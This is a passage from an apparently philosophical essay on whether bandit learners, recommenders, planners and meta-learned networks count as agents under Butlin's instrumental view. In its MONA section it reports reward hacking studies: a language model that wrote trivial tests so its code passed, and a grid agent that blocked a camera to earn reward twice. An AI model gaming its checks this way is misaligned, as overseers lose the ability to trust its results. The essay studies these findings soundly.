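where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm already. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose that after 20 pulls, arm A has paid out 10 times in 16 and arm B twice in 4. Arm A has the better average, 0.625 against 0.5. But its bonus is only 0.62, while arm B's is 1.23, so the totals are 1.24 and 1.73 and UCB1 pulls arm B. Each pull of an arm shrinks its bonus. While the learner leaves an arm alone, the bonus grows, but more and more slowly.

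Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true average. At every step it draws one value at random from each distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. If the arms pay 0 or 1, and every average from 0 to 1 was equally likely to begin with, then after s wins and f losses the chance that the next pull pays out is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

For arms A and B this gives 0.61 and 0.5. The draws for arm B vary more widely because the learner has tried it fewer times, so the learner still pulls arm B some of the time.

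In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) compared these rules on randomly generated problems, tuning ε and the size of the UCB1 bonus for each type of problem. With 5 arms and 500 pulls, random choice earned an average of 250, greedy 381, epsilon-greedy 388, Thompson sampling 402 and UCB1 406. With only 10 pulls, which leave little time to use what exploration reveals, greedy earned 6.6, about as much as UCB1 at 6.7, while Thompson sampling earned 5.7.

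### Why Butlin excludes bandit learners

Butlin concludes that systems for solving bandit problems are "not generally agents", because the state of the environment doesn't change. Such a system can find the best arm quickly and collect a large total reward without exploiting any effect of its outputs on its later inputs. On the instrumental view, an agent's learning has to be sensitive to such effects.

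The mathematics of reinforcement learning supports him. A bandit has only one state, so the transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is 1 whichever arm the system pulls. Suppose a Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.9 plays the arms that average 0.7 and 0.4. Either pull leads back to the same state, where the system can earn an average of 0.7 a step, so later rewards add 6.3 to the estimate for each arm. The estimates settle at 7 and 6.7. They differ by 0.3, as they would with a discount factor of 0, so counting later rewards makes no difference to the choice.

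Butlin and colleagues are more cautious. In a footnote, they call bandit systems only "a possible exception" and don't develop the point. Even the word "generally" in Butlin's article leaves room for some bandit learners to be agents, though he doesn't say which.

### The value of information

Pulling an arm changes what the learner knows, and so how well it can choose later, even though the arms stay the same. Exploring can therefore have instrumental value as a means to later reward. Butlin doesn't discuss this objection, but it is serious, and an example with only two pulls is enough to show why.

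Suppose the learner knows that one arm pays 0.52 on average. The other arm pays 0 or 1, and its chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The unknown arm pays 0.5 on average, so the known arm is the better choice for a single pull.

With two pulls, choosing the known arm both times is worth 1.04. If the learner tries the unknown arm first, it can expect 0.5 from that pull. Half the time the arm pays 1. That is evidence of a generous arm, and by the formula above the chance of a second payout rises to 2/3, so the learner pulls it again. The other half of the time it pays 0, the chance falls to 1/3, and the learner goes back to the known arm. Altogether this is worth

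0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.52 ≈ 1.09

| First pull | Expected from first pull | Expected from second pull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known arm | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Unknown arm | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.09 |

Trying the unknown arm first lowers the expected reward from the first pull by 0.02 and raises the expected reward from the second by about 0.07. The gain comes entirely from being able to use the first result to choose the second pull. If the learner saves the unknown arm for the second pull, its expected total is only 1.02, because no pull remains in which to use the information.

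Exploring, like recharging for the can-collecting robot, means accepting less reward now for more later. In both cases, the better choice depends on the discount factor. Here, exploring is better if γ is above 3/11, or about 0.27. Below that, the known arm is better, so a myopic learner would never try the unknown one.

### Treating beliefs as states

The objection can be made mathematically precise by describing the bandit in terms of what the learner has found out about its arms, rather than the arms themselves, which never change. If the arms are independent and pay 0 or 1, the state can be a record of how many times each arm has paid out and how many times it hasn't. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) note in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* that the best possible player needs to remember only these counts.

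In the two-pull example, the record for the unknown arm starts at (0, 0), meaning no wins and no losses. Pulling the arm moves the record to (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability 1/2. From (1, 0), another pull leads to (2, 0) with probability 2/3 and to (1, 1) with probability 1/3. Pulling the known arm leaves the record unchanged. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) now depends on a, so the bandit has become a full sequential problem in which some states are worth more than others and the learner's choices affect which ones it reaches. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive decision process, and Mikulik and colleagues cite Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis on the subject.

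Q-learning behaves differently when it has these records as inputs. Suppose it plays the two-pull game repeatedly, with a fresh unknown arm each time and no discounting. Its estimates for the first pull will approach 1.09 for the unknown arm and 1.04 for the known one, so it will learn to explore. With the same update rule but no records, it could learn only that unknown arms pay 0.5 on average and the known arm 0.52, and it would settle on the known arm.

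The drawback is the number of states. Two unknown arms have 176,851 possible records after 100 pulls, and ten arms have more than a billion trillion. In 1979 John Gittins published a way to avoid this problem when the run goes on indefinitely and rewards are discounted. He showed that the best possible policy is to calculate a number for each arm from that arm's record alone, and always pull the arm with the highest number. This number, the Gittins index, is the sure payment per pull that would be as attractive as having the arm available to play. A rough equivalent in the two-pull game is 5/9, or about 0.56, because the unknown arm is worth trying first if the known arm pays less than that. The unknown arm pays only 0.5 on average, and the difference is the value of the information gained by trying it.

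### Does a change in belief count?

A defender of Butlin could reply that the records belong to the learner, not to its environment. A pull doesn't change the arms, and calling the learner's beliefs "states" doesn't give its outputs any effect on the world. This fits Butlin and colleagues' description of pursuing goals as a matter of changing the environment.

In practice it is hard to say whether the records belong to the learner or to its environment. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained language models to play five-armed bandits. Before each choice, the model received a text listing how often it had pulled each arm and the arm's average reward. A program outside the model kept this tally. The model's choices therefore affected its next input, although the arms were as fixed as in any other bandit. The game would have been the same if the model had kept the tally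 in its own memory, so whether a learner is an agent surely shouldn't depend on where the tally is stored.

The reply also clashes with how people ordinarily talk about means and ends. Someone who studies a map before setting out does so as a means to arriving, even though studying it doesn't change the roads. An account of agency could treat finding things out as a special case, but it would need a reason, and the fact that the world stays the same isn't obviously a good one.

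### Exploration that the designer built in

A better reply is that UCB1 doesn't learn to explore. It learns the average reward of each arm, but its designers wrote the uncertainty bonus into the formula, and the bonus would be the same if exploring had never led to higher rewards. In this respect it resembles the robot that follows a programmed route through a maze. UCB1's pulls are useful as means, but its learning responds only to the immediate reward from each arm, not to that usefulness. The same is true of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Butlin doesn't make this reply, but it follows from his requirement that the learning process be sensitive to instrumental value.

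DQN's way of exploring is built in too, since its designers programmed it to make random moves. That doesn't disqualify it as an agent, because the case for its agency depends on what it learns about the consequences of its moves.

A player that follows the Gittins index is a harder case. It updates its record of each arm from experience, and its calculation accounts for what a pull might reveal and what the player could then earn. R-Max, which Butlin accepts as an agent, also combines learned estimates with a look-ahead calculation that its designers wrote. One difference is that R-Max learns from experience which states follow which actions, while the Gittins player starts with the rule for revising its beliefs. But the probabilities it puts into the rule come from results. After one win, for example, the probability it gives to a win on the next pull rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The Gittins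 player seems to have a fair claim to be an agent if a change in the record counts as a later input, and no claim otherwise, so this case depends on the earlier dispute about belief.

### Networks that learn to explore

The reply about designers doesn't work for a system that has learned to explore. In 2016, Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues independently built such systems from recurrent neural networks, which carry some of their activity from one step to the next and so can remember earlier results. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning to increase the total reward over a whole run of pulls.

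In the simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues, each run was 100 pulls on a new pair of arms. At each step the network received its last choice, the reward for it and the number of the pull. After 20,000 runs of training, the researchers fixed the weights and tested the network on 300 new runs. It still adapted to each pair of arms, because its activity changed with the results even though its weights could not. For the best 5 of 100 training settings, its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling or UCB, but higher than that of the Gittins index. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, it did no better than chance.

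The network learns in two ways. Within a run, its activity comes to reflect which arm pays better. Over thousands of runs, training changes its weights, which shapes how it searches for the better arm. A pull that uncovers a good arm early leads to a larger total reward, so training tends to strengthen whatever produced that pull. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a system that must maximise reward over a series of episodes implicitly needs to explore quickly. Wang and colleagues encouraged random choices during training, but they reduced that encouragement to zero by the end and never gave the network a formula like the UCB1 bonus. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes a similar point, that the best possible play in such systems is the solution training arrives at, not an assumption somebody programmed in.

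Another of their experiments gives the clearest evidence that a network can learn the value of information. It used eleven arms and only five pulls per run. One of the first ten arms, the target, paid 5, and the other nine paid 1. The target changed from run to run. The eleventh arm never paid more than 1, but its payout revealed which arm was the target. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. On the first pull, the eleventh arm would pay 0.55 on average, while any other arm would pay 1.4.

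The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first, which paid little but revealed the target, and then to pull the target on the remaining four pulls. This strategy earns an average of 20.55, compared with 11 for a player who ignores the eleventh arm and searches for the target. Neither Thompson sampling nor the UCB rule used the eleventh arm to find the target. Thompson sampling searched the other arms, because it pulls an arm only when that arm might be the best, and the eleventh arm never could be. The UCB rule tried every arm once, even after it had found the target.

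These networks do not always explore well. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network that Duan and colleagues trained earned 439, compared with 464 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index's performance, so the shortfall came from the reinforcement learning and not from a limit on what the network could represent.

Mikulik and colleagues studied the internal activity of networks of this type. They chose tasks simple enough to calculate the best possible play, including four two-armed bandits with runs of 20 pulls. The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the best possible player. The researchers then trained a second network to translate the first one's activity into the records that the best player would keep. The translation was accurate, and choices based on the translated records closely matched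 the network's own.

Translation in the other direction was less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more than they need, such as the order in which wins and losses came. They also found that in the bandit tasks even untrained networks carried much of the information in the records, probably because any large recurrent network retains traces of its inputs. Training therefore seems to add mainly the ability to choose well based on past results, rather than the memory of them. Still, something close to the states in a Bayes-adaptive decision process exists inside the trained network and guides its choices, so those states are more than a mathematical redescription of the problem.

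### Exploration without training on later rewards

A system can explore well, however, without having learned that exploring increases later reward. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to play three-armed bandits, using the same algorithm as DQN. They expected it to explore only if the same arms stayed for many pulls, the model remembered earlier pulls, and the training counted later rewards.

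The first two expectations held up. On a scale where random play is 0 and perfect knowledge of the arms is 1, the model scored 0.70 when the arms stayed the same for an average of 30 pulls, ahead of Thompson sampling at 0.61. It scored 0.04 when the arms changed after every pull, and −0.05 when its memory was very short. But when the discount factor between pulls was 0, so that training counted only immediate reward, the model did about as well as before. It still varied its choices at first and became more consistent as results came in.

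Rentschler and Roberts call their tentative explanation "pseudo-Thompson Sampling". The model's estimates of immediate reward may shift with small details of its input, resembling random draws from the range of plausible values. It would then try different arms for much the same reason as Thompson sampling does. They say they haven't established this theoretically. They also measured exploration mainly by total reward, which is indirect, and varied early choices might be noise that happens to be useful. Counting later rewards did help in a gridworld, where the model had to reach a goal over many steps, raising the score from 0.41 to 0.67.

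The eleven-armed bandit could be used to distinguish the two kinds of learner. Its informative arm gives a reward of at most 1, and every other arm gives at least 1, so a learner that estimates only immediate reward has no reason to prefer the informative arm, however much its estimates vary. Nobody seems to have run this test on a model trained with a discount factor of 0.

In a related comparison, Chen and colleagues trained some language models on the rewards from whole runs of 50 pulls. They gave others a reward of 1 for each choice that agreed with UCB and 0 for each that didn't, so each answer could be graded on its own, much as in single-reply training of language models. Both methods brought the models to about the level of UCB and Thompson sampling, but they differ on the instrumental view. In the first, the later rewards from exploring can shape the model's choices. In the second,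 the model explores because it was trained to match UCB, whose designers understood why exploring is useful.

The trained models were also greedier than one might expect. Chen and colleagues report that they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and miss the best arm for the rest of a run. Models that learned to imitate UCB often earned more than UCB itself by dropping an arm after a few bad results. Training on total reward can teach a system something about the value of information without making it explore reliably.

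### The problem or the learner

The term "bandit system" covers any system that solves a certain kind of problem, however it learns. Wang and colleagues, like Butlin, describe bandit tasks as ones in which actions do not affect the task's underlying state. Yet Wang and colleagues' network and UCB1 can face the same arms and still differ in the respect that matters to Butlin. If the exception depended only on the problem, both systems would be exceptions or neither would.

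Butlin doesn't discuss networks of this kind, but his definition seems to count the one that learned the eleven-armed bandit as an agent. The network learned to choose its outputs in response to its inputs. Those inputs include its last choice and the resulting reward, so each choice affects its next input. Training adjusted the network in response to these connections, so as to increase reward over whole runs. The network pulls the eleventh arm because doing so led to higher rewards later, which is the kind of explanation Butlin asks for.

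The opposite case is a Q-learning system that has only ever played an ordinary bandit and whose inputs include no record of past results. It uses the same update rule that makes DQN an agent, but the rule's estimate of later rewards can't favour one arm over another, because every arm leads back to the same state. The system's outputs would have been the same if it had ignored later rewards, so on Butlin's view it presumably isn't an agent, though the same program would become one if it learned an Atari game. Whether a system falls under the exception therefore depends on both its algorithm and the problem it was trained on. The exception covers systems whose training gave the later benefits of a choice no chance to affect what they learned, which includes most standard bandit algorithms.

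One can still exclude every bandit learner, including the network with the eleven arms, by insisting that pursuing a goal means changing the environment. This position is consistent, and the conditions in the consciousness report allow it, but it has an awkward result. Suppose the eleventh arm switched the target on instead of revealing it, so that no arm gave a reward of 5 until the network had pulled the eleventh. The network could learn to make the same first pull, by the same training and for the same later reward. On the strict view, that pull would now be part of pursuing a goal, even though it was not in the original game.

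## A news recommender that learns one click at a time

In an ordinary bandit problem, choosing an arm doesn't change the rewards that any arm is likely to give. This may not be true when the arms are news stories and the rewards are clicks, because what people read can change what they want to read next. Engineers can still train a recommender as if its choices had no such effect. The recommender then influences its own later inputs but doesn't learn to take that influence into account.

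In 2009 the front page of Yahoo! gave its most prominent position to one article from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated the choice of article as a contextual bandit problem. Each visit is one step. The input describes the visitor and the available articles, the output is an article, and the reward is 1 if the visitor clicks on it and 0 otherwise.

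Their algorithm, LinUCB, extends the UCB rule to visitors who differ from one another. It describes a visitor by a short list of numbers, x, which mostly measure how closely the visitor resembles each of five groups of readers. It assumes that the chance of a click on article a is a weighted sum of these numbers, estimates the weights θₐ from past visits, and shows the article with the highest value of

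x·θₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the estimated chance of a click. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix Aₐ summarises the visitors who have already seen the article, and α sets the size of the bonus.

If x recorded only which group a visitor belonged to, the formula would reduce to counting. For an article that n members of the group had seen and c had clicked on, the estimate would be c/(n + 1) and the bonus α/√(n + 1). Suppose α is 0.5. An article with 10 clicks from 99 views scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, and an article with 2 clicks from 24 views scores 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, so LinUCB shows the second.

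Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on a log from Yahoo!, which had shown randomly chosen articles on a random sample of about 36 million visits during a week in May 2009. Whenever an algorithm chose the article that the visitor had seen, the researchers counted the result and let the algorithm learn from it. Otherwise, they skipped the visit. On a scale where random choice scores 1, an epsilon-greedy rule that treated all visitors alike scored 1.596 and the best version of LinUCB scored 1.795, a gain of 12.5 per cent. When the algorithms could learn from only 1 per cent of the data, a version of LinUCB that applies what it learns about one article to others beat epsilon-greedy by 20.1 per cent.

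The test is reliable if visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption Li and colleagues think may be reasonable for different users. Under this assumption, the choice of article doesn't affect who arrives next or what they like. The recording couldn't have revealed such an effect anyway, because its visitors had responded to random articles and not to LinUCB's choices. LinUCB can still run when its visitors change over time, but each update uses only the visitor, the article and the click, and leaves out any effect the article had on later visits.

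On a real site, a recommendation may have a large effect on the algorithm's later inputs. Yahoo!'s description of a visitor drew partly on what that person had already read on its sites, so a successful recommendation could change the algorithm's input the next time the same person came. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two further effects. Readers who dislike what a site shows them may stay away, so those who like it become a larger share of its visitors. Experiments have also found that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate, which presumably increases interest in similar stories. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs.

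### A discount factor of 0

A small game shows what it means for learning to ignore such effects. A reader visits a site twice. On the first visit, the recommender can show gossip, which gets a click 30 per cent of the time, or local news, which gets a click 20 per cent of the time. A reader who saw gossip comes back bored and clicks on the best available story 10 per cent of the time, while one who saw local news comes back interested and clicks 50 per cent of the time. With a discount factor of γ, starting with gossip is worth 0.3 + 0.1γ and starting with local news 0.2 + 0.5γ.

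| Discount factor | Gossip first | Local news first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.65 |

A Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0.9 learns to give up some clicks on the first visit for more on the second. With a discount factor of 0, it settles on gossip, however long it trains. The readers are the same in both cases, and the first story affects what they do on the second visit. The myopic system receives an input that distinguishes bored readers from interested ones, and it learns which story suits each. But its update for the first choice has no term for the second visit, so it can't learn to choose a first story that keeps readers interested.

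The myopic recommender therefore meets the first of the consciousness report's three conditions, that outputs affect later inputs, but it still isn't an agent on the instrumental view. Unlike the rewired AlexNet, it learns from reward, but Butlin evidently doesn't consider that enough for agency, even in a system whose outputs affect its later inputs.

This verdict is harder to accept than the one on AlexNet. The recommender shows gossip because gossip has brought clicks, and a click is something that happens in the world. Similarly, Dretske's bird learned to peck at red pellets because they tasted good immediately, and a bird with a discount factor of 0 would have learned this too. Real birds presumably also learn from delayed rewards, so they can count as agents on the instrumental view. But if some simple animal learned only from immediate reward, the view would imply that it never did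 anything, and many people would rather call the animal short-sighted. A defender of the view would have to say that the animal's behaviour is closer to a well-trained reflex than to action.

### When an outer process rewards the later effect

Setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee that the finished system will behave myopically. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both that move and the previous one, which it doesn't observe.

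| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner 0.5 more now, whatever it did last time, but cooperating raises its next reward by 1. A learner that cooperates with probability p at every step therefore averages p − p/2 − 1/2, or (p − 1)/2, which is highest when it always cooperates. A selection process will favour defection if it compares single outputs by their immediate reward, but cooperation if it compares whole learners by how well they do.

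Learners that adjusted their policies with a discount factor of 0 almost always ended up defecting. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. The same happened when the outer loop was a reinforcement learning algorithm that added up reward over several steps, but not when it counted only one step. In a supervised version of the test, an outer loop led a predictor to make poor guesses about one number because they made another number easier to predict later.

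To undo the effect, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the game at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner to arrive. This brought cooperation down to nearly its original level in most settings.

They also built a toy news site with both kinds of influence on readers programmed in. Over 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate faster than those without it, and they also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The difference in how much the readers changed appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and swapping the environments didn't help here. Since the simulation guaranteed some shift, we can't use the experiment to estimate how much real recommenders change their readers. It does show that an outer loop can increase the change even when accuracy, the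 measure of success, stays the same.

On the instrumental view, agency depends on the whole process that led to a system's outputs, including any outer loop. A recommender could then be an agent even though each update accounts only for the next click. The case is strongest for the outer loop that was itself a reinforcement learning algorithm. Population-based training is more doubtful, because it resembles natural selection, which Dretske did not count as learning. Engineers who tried several versions of a recommender and kept the one with the most clicks after three months would be doing something similar by hand.

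### Training that is myopic by design

Some researchers want training to ignore the later effects of a system's outputs. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some reward hacks take several steps, and a human overseer may not recognise the early steps as part of a hack. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, sets the discount factor to 0, so that a reward at the end of a plan can't reinforce the steps that led to it. To replace the lost foresight, an overseer judges how useful each step looks for the future and adds this approval to the step's immediate reward.

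In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward first for correct tests and then for code that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.

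Both models had the same reward scheme, and both were in a loop, since the tests each one wrote became part of its input when it wrote the code. They differed in whether the reward for the code could affect how the model learned to write tests. Only the ordinary model learned to write tests for the sake of what they made possible later, which is the difference that matters on the instrumental view.

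Farquhar and colleagues also prove that at any step, an ordinary system has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA system has none. They say a system has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly would let the system do better by the measure it is trained on. They add that a MONA system may still carry out a long reward hack for some other reason, since MONA only stops the training from encouraging it.

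The change from one kind of training to the other can be gradual. In a grid game, a system earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. By blocking the camera, the system could push in both boxes and earn the reward twice. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, it pushed in a single box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With less accurate approval, though, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

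Approval complicates the question of whether the system is an agent. A MONA system learns outputs that are useful later, but the foresight comes from the overseer, much as UCB's designers supplied the foresight for the language models that earned reward by agreeing with UCB. This depends on where the approval comes from. At one extreme, the overseer could play out the rest of the episode in the real environment and base the approval on the final reward. The discount factor would still be 0, but, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the training would be equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning. In another of their experiments, reward hacking came back when a frozen model finished the task and its result set the approval. So whether a learner is insensitive to later effects depends on what went into the reward as well as on the discount factor.

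The length of a step also matters. If the news recommender chose both of a reader's stories at once and received the total number of clicks as a single reward, it could learn to begin with local news even with a discount factor of 0. On the instrumental view it still wouldn't be an agent, because the pair of stories would now be one output with nothing after it. Yet it would show readers the same stories as a recommender that was an agent. The view therefore needs a principled way to divide a system's activity into separate outputs.

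### What a system must know to reach distant goals

A myopic recommender can do its job perfectly without any knowledge of what its stories do to readers' later visits. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result. They study systems that receive a goal along with the state of the environment. A goal can have several stages, such as reaching one state and then another, and the number of stages is its depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, a system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If n is more than 1, anyone who knows how the system would choose can estimate every transition probability p in its environment with an error of at most

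√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If p is 0.5 and the system is perfect (δ = 0), the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 with goals of depth 51. A system that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs goals of depth 101 for the same guarantee.

The proof uses goals that a system can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. As a simplified example, suppose a button sometimes opens a door. The system chooses either "at most 30 times in 100 presses" or "more than 30 times", and succeeds if the door opens as often as it chose. Its choice indicates which outcome is more likely, and repeating the question with other numbers shows roughly how often the button works.

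If a system only has goals that it must achieve with its next output, we can't infer limits on any single transition probability from its choices, even if it chooses perfectly. If it picks one of two buttons to open a door, that button is at least as likely to work as the other, but both might work nearly always or hardly ever.

Richens and colleagues call the set of estimates a world model. They also recovered world models from systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The models became more accurate as the systems mastered deeper goals, although every system failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to systems that choose partly at random, whose choices yield a less accurate model.

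It doesn't follow that having a world model is what makes something an agent. The theorem applies to systems that can pursue many goals in one environment, so it doesn't cover DQN, which learns to pursue only one in each game. It also applies regardless of how a system became competent. If good approval had made a MONA system competent at goals with many stages, its choices would reveal a world model too, even though its training never passed a later reward back to an earlier step. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the policy encodes a model, not that the system plans with it. The term "world model" is also loose, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

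### Inputs that only seem to depend on outputs

The myopic recommender is in a loop that its learning ignores. In the consciousness report's case of coincidence, there is no loop, but the inputs look as if there were one. Suppose that in the two-visit game a coin toss decides whether the reader comes back bored or interested, whatever the first story was. By luck, the coin might make every reader of gossip bored and every reader of local news interested, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening in ten runs. Given the same clicks, a recommender with a discount factor of 0.9 would make the same updates as in the real game. It could learn to start with local news, giving up clicks on the first visit without improving its chances on the second.

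Unlike the consciousness report, a theory of agency can distinguish this recommender from a genuine agent, so it has to specify what the first condition is about.

If the condition concerns only the world, it is very easy to meet. The myopic recommender meets it, and so does a thermostat, which warms the room whose temperature it measures. If the condition concerns only the learning process, the lucky recommender meets it, even though showing local news first never did any good. People often act for the sake of effects that don't follow, as when they press a pedestrian crossing button that turns out to be disconnected. But they press it because other buttons have worked for them, whereas the lucky recommender has no such history.

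The better answer is that the condition concerns both and requires a connection between them. The real effects of a system's outputs must have helped to shape what it learned. This fits Butlin's account of goals, which explains an output by what it has tended to contribute to later reward. That explanation would be false of the lucky recommender. A drawback is that two systems could be identical inside and only one of them be an agent, but Butlin already accepts that a system's history can make this difference.

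One of the learners that Krueger and colleagues trained is hard to classify. It used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop, and in 3 of 5 runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A learner that repeats its moves usually gets 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperating can look as good as defecting. Its past cooperation had raised its reward, but the update credited the present move. The effects of its outputs therefore shaped what it learned, but only through this error. Butlin's definition probably excludes it, because the only function of its update rule is to raise immediate reward.

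## Thermostats, planners and networks that have stopped learning

The myopic news recommender learns all the time but takes no account of the later effects of its outputs. Many other machines produce outputs that are good means to a later result without having learned to do so.

A thermostat is the simplest case. It interacts in a loop with the room it heats. Butlin notes that it also has an internal state that correlates with low temperature and causes the output, much as Dretske requires. But this state controls the heating because an engineer wired it that way, not because doing so had worked in the past.

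It is harder to say whether a thermostat has a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can describe even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, as having the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. They argue that ruling out such descriptions requires a principle about what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. Butlin's principle is that a system must have a history of the right kind of learning, and this choice isn't arbitrary if there are good reasons for requiring learning.

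The robot that follows a programmed route through one maze looks a little more like an agent, because its left turn at the first junction is useful only as a step towards the exit. But the robot would turn left even if the passage were blocked. According to Butlin and colleagues, Russell and Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy if its success depends on what its designer already knew about the task. By that standard, the maze robot has no autonomy.

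### A planner with a supplied model

A planner is a more serious candidate, because it works out its own route. In Butlin's usage, planning means taking a model of the environment from the programmer and using it to find the best policy. One standard method is value iteration, which gives every state s a value V(s), starts them all at 0 and recalculates them in repeated sweeps:

new V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × [sum over s′ of p(s′ | s, a) × old V(s′)]

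Suppose the programmer of the can-collecting robot supplies the following model, which again leaves out searching on a low battery.

| Battery | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 4 | High or low, each with probability 1/2 |
| High | Wait | 1 | High |
| Low | Wait | 1 | Low |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | High |

In the first sweep every old value is 0, so only immediate rewards count. The high state gets a value of 4 from searching and the low state a value of 1 from waiting. The second sweep, with a discount factor of 0.9, gives these results for the low state:

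- waiting: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9
- recharging: 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Recharging now has a higher value than waiting. In the high state, searching has a value of 4 + 0.9 × (1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 1) = 6.25, and waiting has a value of 4.6. Further sweeps raise the two state values towards about 27.6 and 24.8, but the best actions stay the same.

The calculation resembles the Q-learning update, since both add a discounted value for the next state to an immediate reward. But here the programmer supplied every number, so the robot's policy can be complete before the robot has moved.

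Butlin denies that planners are agents, though he discusses them only briefly. He grants that planning is a crucial part of model-based reinforcement learning, but says that planning alone involves no learning and that planners "have little autonomy."

If a planner has an accurate model and runs enough sweeps, it finds a policy that collects at least as much reward on average as any other. A learner in the same office may eventually match it, but until then will usually collect less, because it has to discover by trial and error that recharging increases its reward. It may therefore seem odd to call the learner an agent but not the planner.

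Räz (2016) argues in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* that agency requires learning, because an agent must control its behaviour, control requires the mechanism behind the behaviour to be the agent's own, and a system makes a mechanism its own by learning. He discusses a game in which an attacker shows a left or right arrow and then moves, and a defender has to move the same way to block it. The learning defender starts with a weight of 1 on each move for each arrow, and chooses moves in proportion to their weights. In the simplest version, each successful move adds 1 to its weight for that arrow, so the chance of the correct response rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success with that arrow and 9/10 after eight. A second defender, which its designers wired to follow the arrows, blocks every attack from the start. Räz denies it even rudimentary agency, because its designers determined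 everything it does.

He is surely right that performance doesn't settle whether a system is an agent. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any child, but only the child is trying. But the wired defender is an easy case because it never compares one move with another, which makes it more like the maze robot than a planner.

The planner compares its options by what they lead to. If the programmer changed the reward for searching to 0, the planner would switch to waiting the next time it ran its calculation, without having to try anything first. This is much like passing the devaluation test, which Q-learning fails. The planner therefore comes closer to meeting psychologists' standard for intentional action than a learner that Butlin accepts as an agent does.

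Autonomy is also a matter of degree. R-Max, which Butlin accepts as an agent, learns its tables from experience, but its designers supply the look-ahead calculation. If an R-Max robot explored the office until its tables matched the planner's, the two machines would make the same choices, yet only the R-Max robot would be an agent. AlphaGo, the first program to beat the world's best Go players, falls between them. It planned with a model of how moves change the board, which its programmers could take from the rules of Go, but it learned from training which moves and positions were promising. Butlin and colleagues call it an agent, so a supplied model can't by itself rule out agency.

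A planner can't correct itself. If the charger breaks, so that recharging leaves the battery low, the planner will keep returning to its base and earning nothing, because no experience can alter its tables. A robot that kept its tables up to date would stop returning after some failures. But Butlin can't exclude planners because of this weakness, since a trained network with frozen weights would be just as unable to adapt, and he thinks that frozen networks are agents. His reason must concern how the planner came to behave as it does. It recharges because a programmer specified that recharging would lead to more cans, whereas a learner recharges because recharging has led to more cans.

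### Dretske's plant and Dennett's objection

Dretske defended the learning requirement with the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Biologists have linked the change to pollination, since paler flowers attract moths after the hummingbirds have left. Butlin observes that the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season and triggers the change.

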